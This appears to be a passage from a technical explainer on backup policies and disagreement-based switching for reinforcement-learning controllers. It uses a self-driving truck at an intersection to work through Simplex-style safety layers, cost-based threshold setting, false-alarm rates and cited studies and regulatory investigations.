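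The agent decides once a second, so the boundary between switching in time and switching too late is abrupt. At 60 metres from the line and 15 metres per second, the truck can cruise for another second and still have 45 metres left, which is enough to stop. The decision at 45 metres is the last one at which a switch can stop the truck in time, because another second of cruising would leave only 30 metres, which is too short.

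The backup policy in the intersection study follows this boundary so that it never stops the truck in the path of a car. Once the truck can no longer stop before the intersection, the backup policy keeps the action the learned policy recommends. Hoel and colleagues expected a real vehicle to use a more advanced backup policy, but did not think this would change their results significantly.

The switch has no effect past the boundary, because the truck still takes the action whose value estimates disagreed too much. In the detection test with fast cars, the truck had a clear view and started at 7 metres per second, slow enough to stop within a few metres. The near-zero collision rate is therefore evidence only that the switch works when disagreement appears early enough. The same switch would not help a truck that arrives at 15 metres per second and first sees the fast car from 30 metres away.

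The boundary also depends on physical assumptions, which may fail in the same unusual conditions that make the networks disagree. Suppose the road is icy and the truck can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared. At 40 metres from the line and 15 metres per second, the rule assumes a stopping distance of 37.5 metres and brakes. A second later, the truck is 25.75 metres from the line at 13.5 metres per second. The rule now calculates a stopping distance of 30.4 metres, which is more than the distance left, so it gives control back to the learned policy. The truck actually needed 75 metres to stop from its initial speed, so it was never in the recoverable set.

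### From the Simplex architecture to a disagreement trigger

Engineers combined a capable controller with a dependable one long before anyone used ensembles of value networks. In "Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture", Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described software from Carnegie Mellon University for changing a control system while it runs. Lui Sha generalized the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, written under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

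For example, a fast but unproven program can sort a list, and a short check then tests whether the result contains the same items in the right order. If the check fails, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the list again. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, and usually gets it quickly.

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo summarises the paper's main conclusion that reliability depends more on having a simple and reliable core component than on the degree of diversity. Likewise, expanding an ensemble from ten value networks to thirty adds diversity and may improve the trigger, but it does not fix a backup policy that brakes a truck in the wrong place.

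A Simplex switch gives control to the backup when the system is about to leave the region where the designer has verified the backup. If the truck's backup can only brake, this rule would stop the truck at every intersection, because crossing means going past the last point where it can stop. The designer also has to verify when it is safe to complete the crossing. Suppose the road is 8 metres wide and the 12-metre truck starts from rest at the line. At the simulation's maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the truck needs 6.3 seconds to travel the 20 metres needed to clear the road. A car at 25 metres per second covers 158 metres in that time. If no car ever drives faster, the truck can safely go when the road is visible and empty for 158 metres in both directions.

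Two examples show how the Simplex rule differs from a disagreement trigger. In the first, a car is 120 metres away and approaching at a constant 12 metres per second, so it will arrive in ten seconds and the truck has time to cross. The networks would probably agree, because the speed is familiar, and let the truck go. The Simplex rule holds it back because the car is within 158 metres. In the second, a car is 180 metres away and approaching at 35 metres per second, so it will arrive in 5.1 seconds, before the truck is clear. The Simplex rule lets the truck go because the car is beyond 158 metres and faster than the rule assumes. The networks in a good ensemble would probably disagree about such a fast car, which would trigger the backup policy.

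The Simplex rule guarantees safety as long as its assumptions hold, but it requires a model of the system and is conservative whenever the worst case is much worse than the usual one. A disagreement trigger needs no model and can respond to events the designer did not foresee, but it does not guarantee safety or check whether the state is still in the recoverable set. A system can use both and switch to the backup policy when either condition is met.

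Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, consider systems whose main controller may use AI. They argue that existing Simplex backup designs set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. The truck has such a deadline. If the stop line is 40 metres away, a backup policy is useless unless it slows the truck in time.

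Backup policies in reinforcement learning first protected agents during training. *Safe exploration for reinforcement learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) used a safety function to rate how safe each state is and a backup policy to lead the system from a critical state back to a safe one. This let the agent collect varied experience in a simplified gas turbine simulation without breaking safety limits. Such a safety function must cover the states the agent may reach, which is hard in an unknown environment. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) later proposed a method that does not need a global safety function.

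### What different backup policies assume

**A fixed emergency action** is the simplest backup policy. It needs no training and almost no computation, so it is available immediately. It is safe only if the action leads to a safe condition from whatever state the system is in. Hard braking on a highway is unsafe if another vehicle is following too closely, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

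**An older heuristic** is a rule people used before the learned policy, such as the buffer-based rule for video streaming. The evidence for its safety is its past performance, which covers only conditions like those in which it has run. A heuristic is often simple enough to inspect, and it may use different information from the learned policy. The streaming rule is based on how much video the player has stored, so it can still work when the connection behaves in a way that did not occur in the learned policy's training.

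**An optimiser with an explicit model** predicts the results of possible actions and picks a sequence that stays within set limits. Zhang's power grid optimiser plans a single step, but a vehicle or robot usually needs a longer plan, because an action that is harmless now can make a later collision unavoidable.

Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, built a planner with a longer horizon from an ensemble of networks that predict the next state. At every step, the program looks for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the learned policy's proposal. Each network predicts the path that the sequence would produce, with a margin for uncertainty. The program rejects the sequence unless every path, including its margin, stays within the limits and ends in a terminal set, a region where a simple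 controller can keep the system safe. If it finds no acceptable sequence at a given step, it continues with the most recent one that passed, which was already predicted to end in the terminal set.

For the truck, one sequence could be to cruise for one second and then brake to the stop line. The planner would allow the cruise at 60 metres and reject it at 45. This design depends on the model's accuracy, which is least certain in unfamiliar states. Gronauer and colleagues' method produced significantly fewer violations than comparable reinforcement learning methods, but reached zero only after they added a rough prior model of the system. An optimiser can also fail to find a solution before the next action is due.

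**A learned fallback strategy** is a second policy, trained with reinforcement learning to solve the same task differently. *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The car could speed up and pass in front of the first oncoming vehicle, or slow down and pass between two vehicles. Speeding up earned more reward because each time step reduced the reward by 0.1, so ordinary training would keep only that solution.

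To preserve the slower one, they trained a second agent alongside the first and penalised it for driving at similar speeds. At the end of each episode, the second agent received an extra reward of:

$$r_{\text{extra}} = -\frac{\alpha}{M + \delta}$$

$M$ measures the difference between the two agents' speed distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. Lecerf and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\delta$ to 0.1, so the penalty was 10 for copying the first agent exactly, twice the penalty for a collision, and about 0.5 for driving at entirely different speeds. The second agent learned to slow down and pass between the vehicles. When $\alpha$ was too small, it kept behaving like the first agent.

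Lecerf and colleagues then increased the collision radius of the first oncoming vehicle by 50% to imitate a less reliable sensor. The fast policy now collided with that vehicle and its expected return dropped sharply, while the slower policy was unaffected. This early experiment shows that a second solution can still work after a change that makes the first one fail. It does not verify that solution as a backup, because it changed only the vehicle that the fast policy cut in front of. A larger radius around the second vehicle might have caused the slower policy to collide instead. They also left the switch between policies for later work.

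More recent methods try to guarantee that learned backups are safe. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several backup policies to find a set of states in which the system can remain safe. Hand-designed backups often make this set small, so the method trains an additional backup by reinforcement learning to enlarge it. The recovery policy in SEVI is another learned backup.

**A human** can deal with situations that no designer foresaw, and handing over to the driver is a traditional safety measure in automated driving. This assumes that the driver is paying attention, understands the situation and has time to act. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a truck at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres before braking begins and needs 112.5 metres in total to stop. The system therefore needs another backup policy for those five seconds. Asking for help works best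 when the system can wait safely, as a truck can at the stop line.

### A guarantee that needs no uncertainty estimate

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) proves that a system can use an unreliable learned policy and still reach its goal as dependably as its backup policy does. The switch uses only one estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the learned policy's value, so it needs no ensemble or uncertainty estimate.

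The switch stores a reference value, which starts as the estimate for the first state. At each step it works as follows:

1. If the system is in the goal set, the region it should reach and stay in, the backup policy acts.
2. Otherwise, if the current estimate exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount $\nu$, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new reference.
3. If the estimate has not risen enough, a random draw can still select the learned policy. The probability of this may start as high as 100% but must fall towards zero over time. In all other cases, the backup policy acts.

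The main theorem has two assumptions. The value estimate must have a finite upper limit, which a designer can impose by cutting off higher outputs. The backup policy must also bring the system to the goal set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every starting state. If $d(s_t)$ is the distance from the goal set after $t$ steps, the combined policy then has the same property:

$$\Pr\left[\, d(s_t) \to 0 \text{ as } t \to \infty \,\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s_0$$

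In the proof, the learned policy eventually stops being selected. Whenever step 2 selects it, the reference rises by at least $\nu$, and the reference cannot exceed its upper limit, so these selections must stop. The probabilities in step 3 must have a finite sum, so random selections also stop eventually. From then on, only the backup policy acts, and by assumption it can reach the goal from wherever the learned policy has left the system.

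The value estimate can therefore be badly wrong without affecting the guarantee. Malaniya and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the estimate in four simulated tasks. Even when the standard deviation of the noise was 200 times $\nu$, the system reached the goal in every trial, although its return clearly fell in two of the tasks.

Another weakness of the guarantee is that it sets no deadline. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, the upper limit was 0 and $\nu$ was 0.0155. If the first estimate were −100, step 2 could select the learned policy about 6,450 times, far more than the 200 steps in a test episode. Under stronger assumptions, a further theorem limits how far the system is likely to stray within a given time. But if that theorem limits the expected distance from the goal to 1 metre at every step, its bound on the largest distance over 200 steps is informative only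 above 201 metres.

In practice, the results depended on the probability in step 3. The setting that Malaniya and colleagues recommend starts it at 100% and lets it fall quickly enough to average 10% over an episode. With well-trained policies, it gave these average returns, with the share of 100 trials that ended at the goal in brackets:

| Task | Learned policy alone | Backup policy alone | Combined |
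|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) |
| Pole on a cart | −625 (92%) | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

The combination had the highest average return on all three tasks, though its gain over the learned policy on the pole task was not statistically significant. The backup policy supplied 83% to 85% of the actions. The guarantee of reaching the goal does not limit how low the return can be. With a poorly trained policy, the underwater vehicle still reached the goal every time, but its return was −1,889, far below the −660 of the backup policy alone.

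Malaniya and colleagues state that their results do not establish collision avoidance or any other safety constraint, so harm along the way is still possible. They also assume that the backup policy works from every starting state, which is a demanding requirement. The truck's braking rule does not meet it, because a truck that stops at the line and waits there never gets across.

Hoel and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can formally guarantee the safety of a learning-based method. They think a real vehicle would probably need an underlying safety layer in addition to the ensemble. This layer would check every action, whichever policy chose it, and could use a rule like the 158-metre one. The disagreement switch would then reduce how often the layer has to intervene. The wrapper theorem does not remove the need for this layer, because an agent that is guaranteed to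 reach its goal eventually could still have a collision on the way.

### Checks on the backup policy

A designer can test most of these assumptions in simulation before setting any threshold:

1. **Run the backup policy from the states where it would take over.** Starting it only at the beginning of an episode hides the difficult cases, such as a truck already close to the line. If it causes no harm in $n$ independent runs, the designer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. This applies only to the mix of states in the test.
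2. **Make the physical conditions worse.** Halving the braking rate doubles the truck's stopping distance, and the icy-road example shows that a rule with the wrong rate can give up after one second. The rule should use a braking rate that the truck can achieve in the worst conditions it is meant to handle.
3. **Delay the handover.** At 15 metres per second, each late decision adds 15 metres to the distance the truck needs, which rises from 37.5 to 52.5 and then 67.5 metres.
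4. **List what the two policies share.** If both rely on the same camera, a fault that hides a car from one also hides it from the other. Two policies trained in the same simulator may share its mistakes.
5. **Look at where the backup policy leaves the system.** A truck at the stop line is safe from crossing cars, but it also needs a way to resume, or it may wait there indefinitely.

It also helps to run the learned policy from every state in which the backup policy fails. If the learned policy succeeds, it should stay in control there, as it does under the intersection rule. If both fail, the system has to avoid reaching that state.

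### Where no safe backup policy exists

Sometimes the learned policy can be changed so that a backup becomes possible. If the truck first sees the crossing road 20 metres before the line, it can still stop from any speed up to 11 metres per second. Approaching at or below that speed keeps it in the recoverable set until it has a clear view.

Hoel and colleagues obtained this behaviour without writing a speed rule, by training the agent to avoid risk. The agent maximised the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes. In the earlier gamble, with its one-in-ten chance of a collision, an ordinary agent goes because going returns 6.5 on average and stopping returns 3.6. The worst half of the outcomes from going averages 4.9, so an agent with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 also goes. The worst quarter averages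 only 1.6, so an agent with $\alpha$ set to 0.25 stops.

In light traffic with a hidden road, an agent trained with $\alpha$ at 0.5 slowed down before the intersection. Its collision rate was 0.1%, compared with 10.8% for the same type of agent with ordinary training, but its average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. In dense traffic, reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 lowered the collision rate from 1.7% to 0.2% and raised the crossing time from 33 to 45 seconds. Switching to the braking backup whenever the standard deviation of the predicted outcomes reached 2 gave the same 0.2% collision rate with a crossing time of 39 seconds, so a backup policy is still useful when one is available.

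The designer can adjust such a threshold after training, but has to train a new agent for each value of $\alpha$. Hoel and colleagues show why with a small two-step problem. An agent trained to avoid risk makes the right first choice, then declines a gamble and receives 1 for certain. If the designer instead trains an ordinary agent and makes it cautious afterwards, its estimates are still based on it taking the gamble, so it avoids the right first choice and receives 0.

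Increasing the collision penalty is another way to discourage risk, but rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training. Neither method deals with unfamiliar states, because the agent learns its estimates of good and bad outcomes from the same limited experience as its Q-values. If no backup policy can handle those states, the operator has to keep the agent out of them, for instance by limiting the roads and weather in which it drives. Disagreement recorded in simulation can help set those limits and identify situations that need more training.

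## Weighing false alarms against missed detections

When a self-driving truck switches to its backup policy and brakes at a clear intersection, it loses time and forces the drivers behind it to brake too. Lowering the disagreement threshold makes these needless stops more frequent, but it also makes the truck less likely to pull out in front of a car it has misjudged. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many needless stops to accept to prevent one crash.

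### The cost rule

Let $u$ be the disagreement in the current state and $p(u)$ the probability that the learned policy fails at that level of disagreement, meaning that the backup policy would have done better. A false alarm costs $C_F$ on average, and a missed detection costs $C_M$. If the system switches, it makes a mistake with probability $1-p(u)$, so the expected cost is $(1-p(u))\,C_F$. If it does not switch, the expected cost is $p(u)\,C_M$. Switching is cheaper when:

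$$p(u)\,C_M > (1-p(u))\,C_F \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(u) > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

In the intersection example, a needless wait loses 4.5 and a missed collision loses 11.7, so the truck should switch when the probability of failure exceeds 4.5/16.2, or 28%. At that probability, "go" has an expected return of 0.72 × 8.1 − 0.28 × 8.1, or about 3.6, the same as waiting.

A 28% chance of a crash would be unacceptable on a real road. The limit is this high because the training rewards penalize a collision only as much as they reward a crossing. Those rewards help the agent learn, but they need not reflect how much a crash harms people, and the designer can set the threshold using different weights for crashes and needless waits. If a crash is as bad as 1,000 needless waits, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

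Only the ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed detection matters to the decision. Elkan (2001) showed this for two-way decisions in general in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, a published table of loan costs assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal.

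A similar slip would distort the truck's threshold. Suppose the designer measures the loss from a crash against zero, giving 8.1, but measures the loss from a needless wait against a safe crossing, giving 4.5. The limit on crash risk becomes 4.5/12.6, or 36%. The truck would then cross at a 32% risk of a crash, for an expected return of 2.9, even though waiting is worth 3.6.

### Chow's reject rule and the likelihood ratio

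The penalty rule comes from research on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best way for a recognition system to refuse inputs it is likely to get wrong. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, $c$ for a refusal and zero for a right label, the system should refuse whenever its best label is wrong with probability above $c$.

The truck's problem has the same form as Chow's. If the outcomes are rescaled so that a successful crossing has a loss of 0 and a crash has a loss of 1, waiting has a loss of 4.5/16.2, or 0.28, which is the limit from the cost rule. But a refusal in Chow's problem has a fixed loss, whereas a backup policy can fail. If braking prevented only 80% of the crashes, a switch in a dangerous state would gain 9.4 instead of 11.7, and the limit would rise to 0.32.

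Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers impossible in practice. But small errors often don't change the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two classes and a refusal cost of 0.2. The system should answer "positive" whenever that class's probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, the switch depends only on whether $p(u)$ is above or below the limit, so accuracy matters most near the limit.

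A designer can also write the rule in terms of how disagreement is distributed in dangerous and safe states. Let $f_1(u)$ be the density of disagreement in states where the learned policy fails, $f_0(u)$ its density in all other states, and $\pi$ the share of steps that are dangerous. Bayes' theorem gives:

$$p(u) = \frac{\pi f_1(u)}{\pi f_1(u) + (1-\pi) f_0(u)}$$

Substituting this into the cost rule and rearranging gives the likelihood-ratio form:

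$$\frac{f_1(u)}{f_0(u)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}$$

The ratio on the left is how many times more common this level of disagreement is in dangerous states than in safe ones. If 1 step in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the ratio has to exceed about 10. If only 1 step in 10,000 is dangerous, it has to exceed about 100.

A higher penalty for misclassifying a class can therefore offset its rarity. If each class's frequency is multiplied by the penalty for misclassifying it, the best decision rule depends only on the ratio of the two products (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010). *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) similarly shows that in Chow's problem, for any refusal penalty, a threshold on a suitable density ratio leads to the same decisions as Chow's rule.

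### What a single threshold assumes

The most important assumption is that $p(u)$ rises with the disagreement $u$, so that switching is the better choice whenever $u$ exceeds a single threshold. Otherwise, no single threshold can follow the cost rule at every level of disagreement.

Suppose the learned policy fails in 0.1% of states with a variance below 1, in 3% of those between 1 and 4, and in 1% of those above 4. The last group might consist mostly of fast cars driving away from the intersection, which are unfamiliar but harmless. If switching is worthwhile only when the failure rate exceeds 2%, the truck should switch only in the middle group. A threshold of 1 would also make it stop needlessly for the harmless cars. A threshold of 4 is worse, because the truck would still make those stops but fail to switch in the middle group. A designer can check for this problem by sorting simulated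 states by variance and comparing the failure rates.

A fixed threshold also treats every missed detection as equally serious. At 15 metres per second, a miss 60 metres from the stop line matters little, but a miss at 45 metres removes the last chance to stop. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) addresses this problem for a learned treatment policy that can hand over to a human expert. At each step, the method compares handing over now with continuing for one more step, taking later handovers into account in both cases. It can therefore hand over before the situation becomes critical. A simpler option for the truck would be to lower the disagreement threshold near the last point where it can stop.

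### Rare dangers

Even an accurate switch produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose 1 step in 1,000 is dangerous, and the switch fires on 95% of dangerous steps and 2% of safe ones. In a million steps, it fires on 950 of the 1,000 dangerous steps and 19,980 of the 999,000 safe ones. About 95.5% of the times it fires are therefore false alarms.

The switch is still worth using if a missed detection is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm, because it prevents 950 missed detections and causes 19,980 false alarms. Under the training rewards, a miss is only 2.6 times as bad, so the truck would do better without the switch. If a crash is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the switch is clearly worthwhile.

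The result depends heavily on how common danger is, even if the switch itself stays the same:

| Dangerous steps | Share of switches that are warranted | A miss must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 2.1 false alarms |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 21 false alarms |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 211 false alarms |

If half the states in a test were dangerous, about 98% of the switches would be warranted, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the table.

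The break-even cost shows whether the switch is better than no switch, but not whether its threshold is the best. Suppose a lower threshold catches 97% of dangerous steps and fires on 5% of safe ones. Compared with the original threshold, it catches 20 more dangerous steps per million and adds 29,970 false alarms, or about 1,500 for each extra catch. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the lower threshold is still better than no switch but worse than the original threshold.

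A change in conditions can also make a well-chosen threshold wrong. Elkan derived how to update a probability when the base rate changes, which applies here if the distribution of disagreement stays the same within dangerous states and within safe states. If $p(u)$ is 2% when 1 step in 1,000 is dangerous, it rises to about 17% when 1 step in 100 is dangerous. If fog has this effect, a truck whose limit is 10% should continue at that level of disagreement on a clear day and switch in fog.

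### False alarms over a whole episode

The truck decides once a second, so a low false-alarm rate per step can still affect many trips. If each step has probability $q$ of a false alarm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in $n$ steps is:

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a 100-step episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the share of affected episodes at 5%, the designer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per step.

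False alarms are rarely independent, because the same car can keep the networks in disagreement for several seconds. If false alarms come in runs of ten steps, a rate of 1% per step means one run in every ten episodes on average, so at most 10% of episodes are affected. The total time under the backup policy is the same as with independent alarms, but fewer episodes are interrupted and each interruption lasts longer.

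*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) gives an example of disagreement that builds up over time. The simulated car made four decisions a second. Before one collision, the relative disagreement rose significantly while the car was making the wrong choices. Alarms in such an episode would cluster, but they would be warranted.

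False alarms can also cluster across a fleet. If 1,000 vehicles each independently need help 1% of the time, about ten need it at any moment, and more than twenty at once would be unusual. But a shared cause can make hundreds stop together.

This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before going. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge of requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), blamed Waymo's management of the operation rather than the cars' software, because the company could not help so many vehicles at once. A commentary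 from Stanford CIS describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.

When trucks all use the same ensemble, an unfamiliar signal that makes the networks disagree in one truck is likely to do so in the others. The harm from a false alarm then depends on how many other vehicles have stopped. An average false-alarm rate from ordinary days would greatly underestimate that harm.

### The price of each avoided collision

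In 2021, Hoel and colleagues tested a truck-driving agent in dense traffic like that used in training. They varied the threshold for aleatoric uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation of the predicted returns. Tightening this threshold for safety can sharply increase how often the truck waits. The experiment used a single network that predicts the distribution of returns, so it did not measure disagreement within an ensemble, but the same trade-off applies.

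The results are again averages over five training runs. The last column below shows the added crossing time per collision avoided, compared with the row above.

| Threshold | Collisions (%) | Crossing time (s) | Added seconds per collision avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 33.0 | – |
| 4.0 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 63 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 34.7 | 300 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 39.2 | 1,500 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 11,000 |

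For example, tightening the threshold from 3.0 to 2.0 prevents 3 collisions in 1,000 episodes but adds 4.5 seconds to each episode. That is 4,500 seconds in total, or 1,500 seconds per collision prevented. The final tightening step adds 11,000 seconds of waiting, or about three hours, per collision prevented.

The added time per failure avoided is uncertain at both ends of the table. The first step added half a second, but crossing times varied between training runs with a standard deviation of more than a second, so the true figure could be much higher or close to zero. The figure for the final step is uncertain because of rounding. If 0.2% stands for anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and 0.0% for anything below 0.05%, it could be anywhere from 8,800 to 22,000 seconds, which is still a steep rise from the first step.

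*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes a result by Chow that helps explain this pattern: the slope of the best possible curve of errors against refusals equals the rejection threshold. At a threshold of 28%, the next 100 refusals prevent about 28 errors, while at 0.1% it takes 1,000 refusals to prevent one. A system that already refuses the worst cases therefore has to give up many good decisions to catch the remaining errors.

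Adding a second kind of trigger can prevent collisions with less delay than tightening the threshold on the first. Hoel and colleagues also tested an ensemble that estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. With only an aleatoric threshold of 1.5, the agent collided in 0.3% of episodes and took 47.2 seconds to cross. Tightening that threshold to 1.0 removed the remaining collisions but raised the crossing time to 71.1 seconds, which adds about 8,000 seconds of crossing time per collision avoided. Keeping the threshold at 1.5 and adding an epistemic threshold of 1.0 also brought collisions to 0.0%, but with a crossing time of 48.9 seconds, or about 570 added seconds per collision avoided. This is probably because some of the remaining collisions came from situations that were rare in training, where disagreement within the ensemble was a better warning than the predicted spread of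 returns.

These ratios of waiting time to avoided collisions apply only to this simulation. Hoel and colleagues made the crossing cars ignore the truck rather than brake for it, to produce more collisions and clearer differences between agents. Real drivers would usually brake, so avoiding each collision would probably require more waiting time.

### Faster traffic and trucks that run out of time

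In the detection test with faster crossing cars, a strict epistemic threshold prevented almost all collisions, but more trucks failed to cross within the 100-second limit. A strict threshold had the same benefit for the ensemble that estimated both kinds of uncertainty.

This test measured timeouts instead of crossing times, so its results do not give a comparable figure for the delay added per collision avoided. A timeout can also be worse than a delay. When the networks disagree about whether an approaching car will turn off, the truck may only need to wait a few seconds until that becomes clear. But if the traffic itself is unfamiliar, each new fast car can make the networks disagree again, and their disagreement may never fall low enough for the truck to go.

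The threshold also reduced collisions somewhat at 15 metres per second, a speed that did occur in training. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations were so rare in training that the networks still disagreed about them.

The 2020 study by Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg found a similar effect with a different rule, which excluded actions whose estimates had a coefficient of variation above 0.2. In ordinary traffic, this rule eliminated collisions in 100 test episodes. It also prevented most collisions when other cars drove at up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training. In one of these faster episodes, a car approached at 20 metres per second and the agent expected to cross ahead of it. As the agent's car neared the point where it had to brake, every action exceeded the 0.2 limit, so it made an emergency stop. The share of episodes with at least one such stop rose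 with traffic speed. Having no collisions in 100 episodes is encouraging, but still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

### When a false alarm does harm

Needless braking can cause a crash as well as lose time, but the calculations so far include only the lost time. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns heavy trucks made by Daimler whose emergency braking may react to obstacles that do not exist. NHTSA reviewed 347 reports that may relate to the defect. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by 5 miles per hour.

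Another investigation, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), found much less danger. It covers about 25,900 reports of Tesla cars slowing down for no apparent reason while controlling their own speed. Drivers typically reported a drop of 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. They usually pressed the accelerator to override it, and the regulator identified no collisions. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

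Neither investigation shows how often a false alarm leads to a crash, since many false alarms go unreported and people are more likely to report a crash. But simple physics shows why the size of the slowdown matters. If a following driver copies the braking of the vehicle ahead after a delay of $\tau$ seconds, the gap between them shrinks by:

$$\text{lost gap} = \Delta v \times \tau$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the drop in speed. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a drop of 5 miles per hour shortens the gap by about 3.4 metres, and a drop of 20 miles per hour shortens it by about 13 metres. A full stop from 25 metres per second shortens it by 37.5 metres, which may be the whole gap. A backup policy that first slows down gently can therefore make false alarms much less dangerous, provided there is still enough distance to stop.

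False alarms can also weaken the response to real ones when the backup policy depends on a person. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Most alarms are then false, and operators may trust them less and respond more slowly. Studies cited in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* found that between 80% and 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. A switch with only 4.5% warranted alarms would be in the same range, since 95.5% of its alarms would be false.

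The evidence from hospitals that people respond less is fairly strong. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts. Of these, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or turned them off. In an experiment with 15 participants per group, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* found that adjusting the alarm limits to the patient's condition reduced the number of alarms and raised the response rate.

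Results for drivers are less consistent. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* tested warnings of approaching emergency vehicles. At the third event, drivers who had received two true warnings moved over faster than those who had received a false one, but one false warning had about the same effect as two. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped because drivers who ignored the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

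When frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore some alarms, lowering the threshold can reduce safety. Suppose a low threshold detects 95% of dangerous states, but the operator responds to only 60% of alarms and so acts in 57% of dangerous states. A higher threshold that detects 90% and gets a response to 95% of alarms leads to action in about 86%. The cost rule omits this effect because it assumes that each false alarm has a separate, fixed cost, so the designer has to account for it by measuring how often the operator responds at each threshold.

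### When the costs are unknown or disputed

People may disagree about how much worse a missed detection is than a false alarm and still choose the same threshold. In the rare-danger example, having no switch is best if a missed detection is less than 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The original threshold is best between 21 and about 1,500 times, and the lower threshold is best above that. Someone who thinks a missed detection is 50 times as bad would therefore choose the original threshold, as would someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad.

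The intersection results can settle disputes in the same way. A threshold of 3.0 is best for anyone who would accept between 300 and 1,500 seconds of waiting to avoid one simulated collision, and 2.0 is best for anyone who would accept between 1,500 and 11,000 seconds. A chosen threshold therefore also implies how much waiting an operator would accept to avoid a collision. If an operator uses 2.0 in one city and 3.0 in another with similar traffic, it is valuing the same collision differently without a stated reason.

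If people can assign probabilities to different estimates of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, the designer can use the average. For example, if a miss is equally likely to be as bad as 100 or 10,000 false alarms, the designer minimizes expected loss by setting the threshold as if a miss were as bad as 5,050. The average is enough because total loss rises linearly with the loss from each miss.

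When nobody can agree on even a rough range, the designer can set a limit on one kind of outcome instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes two ways to do this. The first sets a maximum risk for accepted cases and accepts as many cases as possible within it. The second sets a minimum share of cases to accept and minimises the risk among them. For a switch, accepting a case means leaving the learned policy in control.

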